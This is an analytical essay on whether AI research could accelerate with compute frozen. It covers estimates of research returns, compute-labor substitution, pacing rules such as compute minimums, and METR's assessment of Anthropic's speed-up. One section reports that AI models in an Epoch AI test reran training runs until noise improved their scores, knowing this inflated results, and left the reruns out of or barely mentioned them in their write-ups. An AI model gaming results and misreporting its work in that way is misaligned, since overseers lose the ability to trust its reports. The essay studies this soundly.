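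The timing of the delay may matter as much as its length. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the delay from a compute minimum set at a fixed share comes at relatively low levels of capability, and starting it earlier postpones the Automated Coder more but lengthens the subsequent takeoff less. The group also modeled a rule under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. Compared with the compute minimums, progress under this rule is faster at low levels of capability and slower at high ones.

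A fixed lag leaves a model further behind when progress is fast. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, a nine-month-old model is three-quarters of an OOM behind the newest one. If it grows by five OOMs a year, the old model is almost four OOMs behind. The lag therefore has little effect if AI research never speeds up much, and its effect is largest during an explosion.

None of these rules removes any chips, so the delay also depends on how long the rules last. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could move the compute back to capabilities research, and progress would then spike. The equations for the tenfold cut suggest how large the spike might be. In the example with N at 5, the company with the cut has software twice as good as that of an uncut company with equally capable AI. If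 it got all its compute back, it would at first progress twice as fast as the uncut company did at that level. This advantage would shrink as its capability caught up with its software.

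## Measured software progress and the returns to research

Researchers estimate the returns to software research, r, from historical data, because no developer has held its stock of chips fixed while multiplying its research workforce, as the simulations assume. If software efficiency and research input both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input over the same years.

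### One calculation, three answers

For language models, Tadepalli uses an estimate, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Software efficiency therefore doubled 1.43 times a year. OpenAI's staff has grown 2.34-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.23 doublings a year. Dividing 1.43 by 1.23 gives an r of 1.16, slightly above the threshold of 1 at which progress on fixed compute accelerates.

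The table keeps the same software figure and changes only the measure of research input, using other growth rates that Tadepalli lists.

| Research input | Growth a year | Doublings a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 2.34-fold | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| Staff and research compute, with compute weighted two-thirds | 3.16-fold | 1.66 | 0.86 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23-fold | 0.30 | 4.8 |

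The same software progress can imply an r well below 1 or close to 5. The 0.86 figure is too high for a hardware freeze, where only labor grows and the same weights give about 0.29.

None of the three measures is clearly right. OpenAI's staff count misses people elsewhere whose ideas OpenAI uses, and the sector-wide count includes many people who never work on frontier algorithms. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that drawing the field too narrowly or too broadly distorts r only if the people left out or wrongly included grew in number at a different rate, as they plainly did in the table. The software and staff trends also cover different periods, with the software trend ending about a year after the staff trend begins.

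### Published estimates

Tadepalli collects estimates from several areas of computing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess in *Estimating idea production*, and Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision and language models.

| Data | r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
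| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Inference cost, pooled with three training measures | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Several areas of AI and computer science | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

Only the language model range lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also studied a third area of AI, but the interval there, 0.38 to 2.71, is too wide to be very informative.

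Part of the spread in estimates of r is probably real, since chess programs and language models may have different returns. The rest comes from differences in what the researchers count as progress. Eth and Davidson, and Forethought, include improvements that make AI more capable, which raises their estimates of r. Tadepalli mainly counts reductions in the compute needed to run AI at a fixed score, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run.

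This inference compute is hard to measure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After adjusting for better hardware, they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). Dividing this rate alone by staff growth gives an r of 1.36.

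Raw prices have fallen much faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score. Better hardware and changes in pricing explain part of the difference. Developers also use extra training compute to reduce the compute a model needs to run, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A developer with frozen hardware couldn't keep doing this for long, so raw prices are a poor guide to progress under a freeze.

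### From 1.4 to 4 and back to 1.2

Forethought's middle value of 1.2 comes from five adjustments. Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1.4 |
| More capable AI is worth more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 |
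| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns shrink before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The last adjustment reduces r by 30 percent, so the five together multiply the starting estimate by about 0.86. If Davidson and Houlden had started from Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for computer vision, they would have ended at 1.1. The language model estimate would have given 1.6, and the chess estimate 0.7. They consider the computer vision data the best available, but a model of AI research should arguably give more weight to language models.

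**Capability gains.** A developer whose training becomes twice as efficient can train a model with twice the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as that gain. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden say they put more weight on the experiments, but they use 2, only slightly below the midpoint. The final r would be 1.02 with 1.7 and 1.5 with 2.5. Some adjustment for capability gains is reasonable, but this one is large and depends on converting ability into headcount, which nobody knows how to do well. Davidson's later check suggested that he had overrated ability.

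Fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompting, all post-training methods, have improved AI a great deal. The computer vision data leave out these gains, so r should probably be higher. But Davidson and Houlden don't show how they arrived at 1.45, and they warn that returns might diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Without this adjustment, r would be about 0.8.

Some of the measured progress came from the extra experiments that growing compute allowed, and a hardware freeze would stop that growth. Forethought's simulation gives labor and experiment compute equal weight. If compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, half of the progress in that model would come from compute, and removing its growth would halve r. If only experiments as large as the biggest training runs matter, r would not change, because growing compute never allowed more of those. Davidson and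 Houlden multiply r by 0.75, which is halfway between these cases, although they don't derive it this way. With a factor of 0.5 instead, r would end up at 0.8.

**Fixed hardware scale.** This adjustment applies only to a hardware freeze. As training runs grew, researchers could look for improvements at sizes that nobody had worked with before, and some of those improvements were easy to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post that draws largely on work by Gundlach and colleagues, gives the example of a mistake about how large a model should be for a given amount of training data. Researchers corrected it only in 2022, perhaps because it mattered little until training runs became enormous. A freeze removes this source of easy gains. If hardware keeps growing, a modeler should leave the adjustment out, which would raise r to about 2.1.

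The size of the adjustment is less convincing. OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it halved every nine. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to hardware scale. But Tadepalli says the nine-month estimate also holds performance fixed. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes 16, so the difference could just as easily come from noise.

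OpenAI's measure also doesn't quite match a hardware freeze. It tracks the size of the training run needed to reach a fixed accuracy, which shrinks every year as algorithms improve, while a developer with frozen hardware would keep training at the same size. Algorithms that work best in large runs would therefore do better under a freeze than in OpenAI's measure, so the adjustment may be too large.

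Davidson now thinks the problem is minor. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he proposes that companies test each year's new algorithms at the previous year's training compute. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead ran the 2026 algorithms at 10^25 FLOP, it might find only a 2.5-fold gain. That would lower the measured growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, whereas Forethought subtracts 44 percent.

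Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, so compute grows even less between measurements. This would make the bias small in companies' own figures, but the 1.4 comes from published research on computer vision, where the bias could be larger.

**Shrinking returns.** Davidson and Houlden expect ideas for better software to become harder to find, as ideas have in most fields. They assume that software is ten OOMs from its ceiling and that r falls by a tenth of its value, or 0.17, with each OOM. Since pre-training algorithms improve by one OOM every two years, software would gain three OOMs by 2030, which would lower r by 0.5.

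That pace now looks slow. If software improves sixfold a year, it gains 4.7 OOMs in the same six years, and r falls to about 0.9. Returns might fall less than this, since a steady decline is only an assumption. Computer chess, an older field with an r of 0.83, is weak evidence that returns shrink over time.

Davidson and Houlden also calculate r for efficiency gains alone, which avoids converting ability into headcount. They lower 1.4 to about 1, because doubling training efficiency may less than double the number of copies that the same chips can run. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and better caching, and conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1. But they leave out the three downward adjustments from their main calculation, which would reduce r to between 0.3 and 0.6. Forethought's case for acceleration on frozen chips therefore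 depends on capability gains being worth a lot.

### How fast software is improving

Estimates of the current pace have risen, though they measure different things.

| Measure | Software gain a year |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Compute to run an open-weight model at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Training compute, with many benchmarks combined on one scale | about 6-fold |
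| Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress | about 10-fold |
| Compute to catch up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, which makes it hard to follow progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a statistical model to put AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale and compare systems that had never taken the same test. They describe their estimate of algorithmic progress as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The scores of finished models also reflect post-training, which may partly explain why the new estimate is higher than 2.7-fold.

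The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match these two with much less compute, but that is weak evidence of how fast the best algorithms improved. For modeling a freeze, the more useful number is how much a developer can gain by training at the same scale with better methods, and the catch-up figure probably overstates that gain.

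OpenAI has also released data that point to a recent acceleration. It measured how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict unseen code from its own codebase, before any fine-tuning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since. Bigger training runs also lower perplexity, so this trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from software.

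In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the stronger claim that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic may not be typical, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a quote from co-founder Sam McCandlish in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

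### If software did more than half the work

Forethought assumes that software contributed half of recent progress. The evidence above is compatible with that but on balance suggests a higher share. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software's share is 40 percent using the 2.7-fold estimate of yearly software progress, 54 percent using the sixfold estimate and 60 percent using the tenfold estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues' breakdown gives 52 percent.

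Kaplan's correction would push software's share up further, because researchers usually estimate software progress as whatever growth compute doesn't explain. Suppose effective compute grows 27-fold a year, and researchers attribute 4.5-fold to bigger training runs and sixfold to software. If training runs actually grew only twofold, software must have improved 13.5-fold, which is nearly 80 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

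If software supplies three-quarters of progress rather than half, a hardware freeze removes a quarter of the usual pace instead of half, at least at first. Fitting three years of progress into one would then take four years' worth of software progress instead of six. In Forethought's simulation, the initial speed-up is at least fourfold in 75 percent of draws and at least sixfold in 60 percent, so the chance of three years of progress in one year might seem to rise by about 15 percentage points.

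Part of that gain is illusory, because Forethought also assumed that software was half of AI progress when it estimated the initial speed-up. It asked five researchers how much fully automated research would speed up AI progress as a whole, and their average answer was fivefold. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to get a tenfold speed-up for software. If software's share is three-quarters, the same answer implies a software speed-up of only 6.7-fold. If the whole range for the initial speed-up shrank in proportion, this would cancel the gain.

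A bigger problem with using recent software progress to predict progress under a freeze is that developers achieved it with more people and more chips every year. Under the growth law with β = 1, software that had been improving sixfold a year would improve only 6.4-fold over three years of constant research input, compared with 216-fold on the old trend. AI labor could make up the difference, and r is meant to indicate whether it would.

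Kaplan's figures describe training runs, but most research compute goes to other things, so they don't show that Anthropic progressed without growing its compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and the extra compute would explain part of the acceleration. Accounting for that compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

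Tadepalli's calculation uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labor while compute stays fixed multiplies it by only 1.46.

### What the growth rates cannot separate

Labor, compute and software have all grown steadily together, so the historical record is consistent with very different explanations of software progress. In the language model example, software doubled 1.43 times a year, OpenAI's staff 1.23 times and spending on research compute about 1.9 times. If researchers produced all the progress, r is 1.16 and progress could accelerate with compute frozen. If compute produced all of it, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, each doubling of compute brought 0.76 doublings of software, extra researchers added nothing, and progress would fade under a freeze.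 Chan and colleagues conclude that because labor and compute grew together, estimates of r are biased upward for a world in which compute is fixed.

The same data also give little information about how quickly progress would speed up or slow down, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. An r of 1.2 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, or from values half as large, which would make the pace change half as much with each doubling of software.

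Newer data won't necessarily improve estimates of r, because AI systems now do a growing part of the research. Headcount therefore misses much of the recent growth in research input, and dividing the fast software progress of 2026 by the growth in staff gives an r that is too high.

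## How much fixed compute slows research

Modelers can't separate the effects of labor and compute in the historical record, so they have looked elsewhere for evidence of how much faster research would go if AI labor multiplied while the chips stayed the same. They usually start with a formula from economics and argue mostly about one number in it. That number has a large effect on the initial speed-up, the first input to Forethought's simulation.

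### The cap on the speed-up

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES, combines two inputs into one output. For AI research it reads:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labor, including the work of AIs. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute counts relative to labor, and ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labor can replace each other.

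Suppose K stays at 1 while labor grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At a ρ of −0.2, it falls to 0.26 when labor has grown 900-fold and to 0.06 when labor has grown a million-fold. With unlimited labor the term disappears, and the formula reduces to

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With compute fixed and equal weights on compute and labor, a negative ρ caps research speed at 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's. If ρ is −0.2, research can never go more than 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers a company adds and however clever they are. The cap is 4 if ρ is −0.5 and 2 if ρ is −1. Forethought's simulation assumes a ρ of zero, which gives no cap. If ρ is positive, labor can replace compute entirely.

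Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means that ρ is negative and there is a cap. The table uses equal weights and includes the 900-fold rise in labor at the start of Forethought's simulation. The last column shows the result raised to the power 0.6, the exponent Forethought uses to account for researchers duplicating one another's work.

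| ρ | σ | Speed-up from unlimited labor | From 900-fold labor | From 900-fold labor, after duplicated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 30 | 7.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 4.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Forethought's middle value for the initial speed-up is 8, about the same as the table's value when ρ is zero. A ρ of −0.2 halves the table's value. The adjustment for duplicated work may be too strict, because part of the 900-fold rise comes from AIs thinking 30 times as fast, which doesn't duplicate work.

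The cap also depends on the weights, which get less attention than ρ. At a ρ of −0.2, raising compute's weight from one-half to two-thirds lowers the cap from 32 to 7.6, and reducing it to one-third raises the cap to 243. Nobody has measured either ρ or the weights well.

### Borrowing the number from factories

Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last long because of this cap. In a post for Epoch AI that Forethought quotes, they cite Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They write that with an elasticity that low, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient, but they say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

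Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, could not tell how they had arrived at that limit, but his own inputs lead to a similar one. Suppose labor and compute matter equally at full automation and r starts at 1.2, Forethought's middle value. If ρ is negative, extra labor matters less as AI labor grows, so r falls. The acceleration ends when r reaches 1, which happens after AI labor has grown 2.3-fold if ρ is −0.4, or 5.4-fold if ρ is −0.2.

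The conclusion is much weaker if r starts high. With r at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, and ρ at −0.4, labor grows almost 100-fold before the acceleration ends. With ρ at −0.2, it grows about 9,000-fold. Erdil and Barnett's objection is therefore strongest when returns are only slightly above the threshold.

Davidson mostly replies that factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories. Most economy-wide estimates of ρ lie between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives caps between about 2 and 100. These estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

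Some of Davidson's other points suggest a higher ρ. The estimates measure what happens when a business gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to cover short periods, and longer studies find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies need time to find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AIs might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost from the start.

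He also argues that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow during an explosion, so the assumption that one is fixed no longer holds.

A skeptic can answer that the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't allow more of these, because the largest runs use all the company's training compute however efficient the software is. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is some of the best evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers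 and total compute both rose over those years and may have made up for the loss.

Davidson considers his argument about the maximum speed-up one of the most important. He finds a maximum below 10× implausible, and one below 30× somewhat implausible, because abundant AI labor could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, optimize every part of the software and come up with better ideas. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. But this reasoning is close to circular as a way to predict the speed-up, because it uses a guess about the maximum speed-up to choose ρ, which determines that maximum.

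He adds that a laboratory has several ways to improve AI and needs only one that doesn't use much compute, such as better scaffolding or better data. Overall, he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone would raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude or more in less than a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

The table shows that with 900 times as much labor, research is 30 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, before adjusting for duplicated work. This threefold difference is present on the first day of Forethought's simulation, which seems to contradict Davidson's claim that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

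### Spending at four AI companies

Data from AI companies would be better than data from factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate from such data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its research costs will use more compute per researcher, and the elasticity measures how much more. If relative wages rise by 1 percent and compute per researcher rises by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2.

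They estimated the elasticity in two ways:

| | Labor and research compute | Labor and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first version measures compute in FLOP. FLOP became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee, so labor and compute look like good substitutes. The second version measures compute by the number of experiments, each as large as the biggest training run, that a company could run with its research compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP cost less. In this version labor and experiments look like strict complements. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, and although the model doesn't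 allow values below zero, this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results have opposite implications for a hardware freeze. If labor and compute have equal weights, an elasticity of 2.58 means that 900 times as much labor would make research about 300 times as fast, or about 30 times after Forethought's allowance for duplicated work. At an elasticity of zero, the extra labor would not speed up research at all. The data therefore don't rule out any part of Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, which is 2 to 32.

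Whitfill and Wu also find that if the elasticity is below 1, acceleration can continue forever only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An elasticity below 1 still allows a temporary acceleration, as in the calculation with r above.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies seldom disclose. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was. The assumption affects the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value throughout. Research compute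 is then always a third of training compute, so once the regression controls for training compute, it only has to explain how many people the companies employed. The −0.10 therefore reflects how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, and contains almost no information about how companies trade people for experiments.

The first estimate also has problems. Companies bought more compute partly because bigger models worked better, and the method can count those purchases as a response to falling prices. The estimate uses only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the elasticity falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they use a different method for compute prices. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a cap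 of roughly 300, which is too high to matter early in an explosion but would eventually end one.

### Asking researchers

Another approach is to ask researchers for estimates. Forethought's initial speed-up relies largely on its five researchers, whose estimates had a geometric mean of 5 for AI progress as a whole, or about 10 for software. With so few answers, a single one ten times as high would have raised the mean from 5 to almost 8, and the software figure from about 10 to about 15. The question was also hard, because the researchers had to imagine a workplace that has never existed and estimate how much its output would depend on machines it did not have.

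In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If ρ were −0.4, as estimated for manufacturing, even unlimited labor could speed up progress at most 5.7 times, so if the median answer is right, the manufacturing estimate can't apply to AI research.

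In interviews for AI 2027, researchers estimated that progress would be about 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute. Forethought's inputs imply about 50 percent, and the inputs behind the AI Futures Model's tenfold cut imply about 60 percent for the same loss of experiment compute. These estimates are reasonably close, but such interview questions can hardly detect a cap on research speed-ups. With Forethought's other inputs, a tenfold cut would slow research by 50 percent if ρ were zero and by 54 percent if it were −0.2. No interview could distinguish those answers, even though speed-ups are unlimited when ρ is zero and capped when it is −0.2.

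People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment from early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but self-reports may be no more accurate. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

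Expert forecasts have also been too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's measurements at Anthropic, published in November, suggest a larger effect.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

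The public evidence is a composite score of many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

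Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust the evaluators' judgment. The company's own numbers provide some support. In an August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup.

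In informal Slack polls, staff reported a far larger gain, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, though it says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An outside estimate from early 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, was much lower, at 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

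Individual workers could be 12 times as fast without the company's research speeding up nearly as much. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. But each experiment still needs chips, and many ideas fail. If staff had 12 times as much effective labor, research would be 2.1 times as fast with Forethought's exponent of 0.3, which is close to METR's estimate. With the exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's equation, it would be 3.9 times as fast.

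The match with Forethought's exponent is weak evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and if the true gain in labor was 3.5-fold, Greenblatt's equation would also give a doubling. Poll answers that overstate the gain and a strong compute bottleneck produce the same gap between personal and company-wide speed, so the gap alone isn't enough to estimate ρ.

Anthropic's compute was not frozen. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but extra compute for experiments could explain part of it. For this reason, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 percent.

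These estimates can be converted into the units of Forethought's initial speed-up. If hardware and software each supplied half of the old pace, and hardware's contribution has not changed, software must have sped up threefold for the total to double. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, it sped up software by a factor of about 2.6. If AI caused less than half of it, the factor is below 2.

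Forethought's range starts at a speed-up of 2 for AI that can do *all* research work. On METR's central estimates, AI that does only part of the work has already sped up research by more than that, so the lowest values now look too pessimistic, though they remain possible on Tadepalli's estimates. We can infer very little from this about the top of the range, since nobody has yet seen a laboratory in which research labor rose 900-fold.

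This evidence weighs somewhat against a very low cap. If ρ were −1, and no amount of labor could more than double the pace of software progress, Anthropic should be running into diminishing returns by now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part of the evaluation most relevant to models of frozen compute, so outsiders cannot check it.

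### AI researchers working alone

People still direct the research at Anthropic, whereas Forethought's starting point requires AIs that can do research without them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of how close current models are. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

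Each AI got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline, or 35 percent by a more generous comparison. However, the method made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline.

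Both models also made misleading claims about their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behavior.

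Newer models did better, probably because the human-written paper was in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 began implementing the method but gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original, even with the paper's text available, so implementing ideas was a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

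The result comes from one task and one published method. Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement, because recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is more relevant to when full automation will arrive than to how large the speed-up will then be. A model that can't yet do the research has no initial speed-up to measure, and a successor that can might make research 4 times as fast or 30 times as fast.

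The size of the speed-up depends on how AI systems use experiments, because a freeze limits how many they can run. An AI that reruns experiments only to make its results look better would waste some of them. Davidson's case for a high ρ assumes instead that abundant AI labor would choose experiments better and stop bad ones early. People would also have to check every claimed improvement, and a research staff of fixed size could check only some of them.

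## Estimates of where software progress levels off

With hardware frozen, software progress can level off because software reaches its ceiling, or because returns to research drop below 1 well before that and progress then slows until it has nearly stopped.

In Forethought's simulation, progress always starts slowing before software reaches the ceiling, because r must fall below 1 on its way to zero there. Extending the calculation for the median run past the first three years gives 58 of 88 possible software doublings after ten years and 66 after a century. The 71st doubling alone would take about 350 years. The median run never gets close to the ceiling, so the ceiling's height matters mainly because it determines how quickly r falls.

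Davidson also expects this order for a reason that doesn't depend on the equations. Ten OOMs is more than many technologies have gained in their whole history, though computing hardware has improved by a comparable amount. He thinks there is a good chance that r drops below 1 somewhere in that range even if it starts higher, especially since AI labor grows enormously while compute does not.

### From the first full AI researcher to the brain

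Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress levels off 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research. They start from the gap between that AI and a human learner.

A human brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes around 10^24 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assume that a developer trains the first full AI researcher with 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest laboratory could use by the end of the decade. The AI would then have used 10,000 times as much compute as a human to learn the same job, which leaves 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of room for training to become more efficient before it matches human learning.

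This comparison requires the trained AI and the human expert to do equally useful research per FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assume this because it fits their definition of full automation. A laboratory with 10^21 FLOP per second for running its AIs could run the equivalent of a million human brains. For a thousand human researchers, that is roughly 30 copies of each researcher, thinking 30 times as fast.

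The estimate of 4 OOMs has a range of 2 to 6 because the brain's compute and the size of the training run are both uncertain. The low end looks more plausible now than in 2025. If an AI trained with no more compute than most Claude models of 2026, which Kaplan puts below 10^26 FLOP, automated research, the gap between its training compute and the brain's compute would be at most 2 OOMs.

### How much better than a brain

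Human learning is not the most efficient learning possible. Davidson asked people how software might learn more efficiently than humans and how much each improvement could help, then had others review the answers.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
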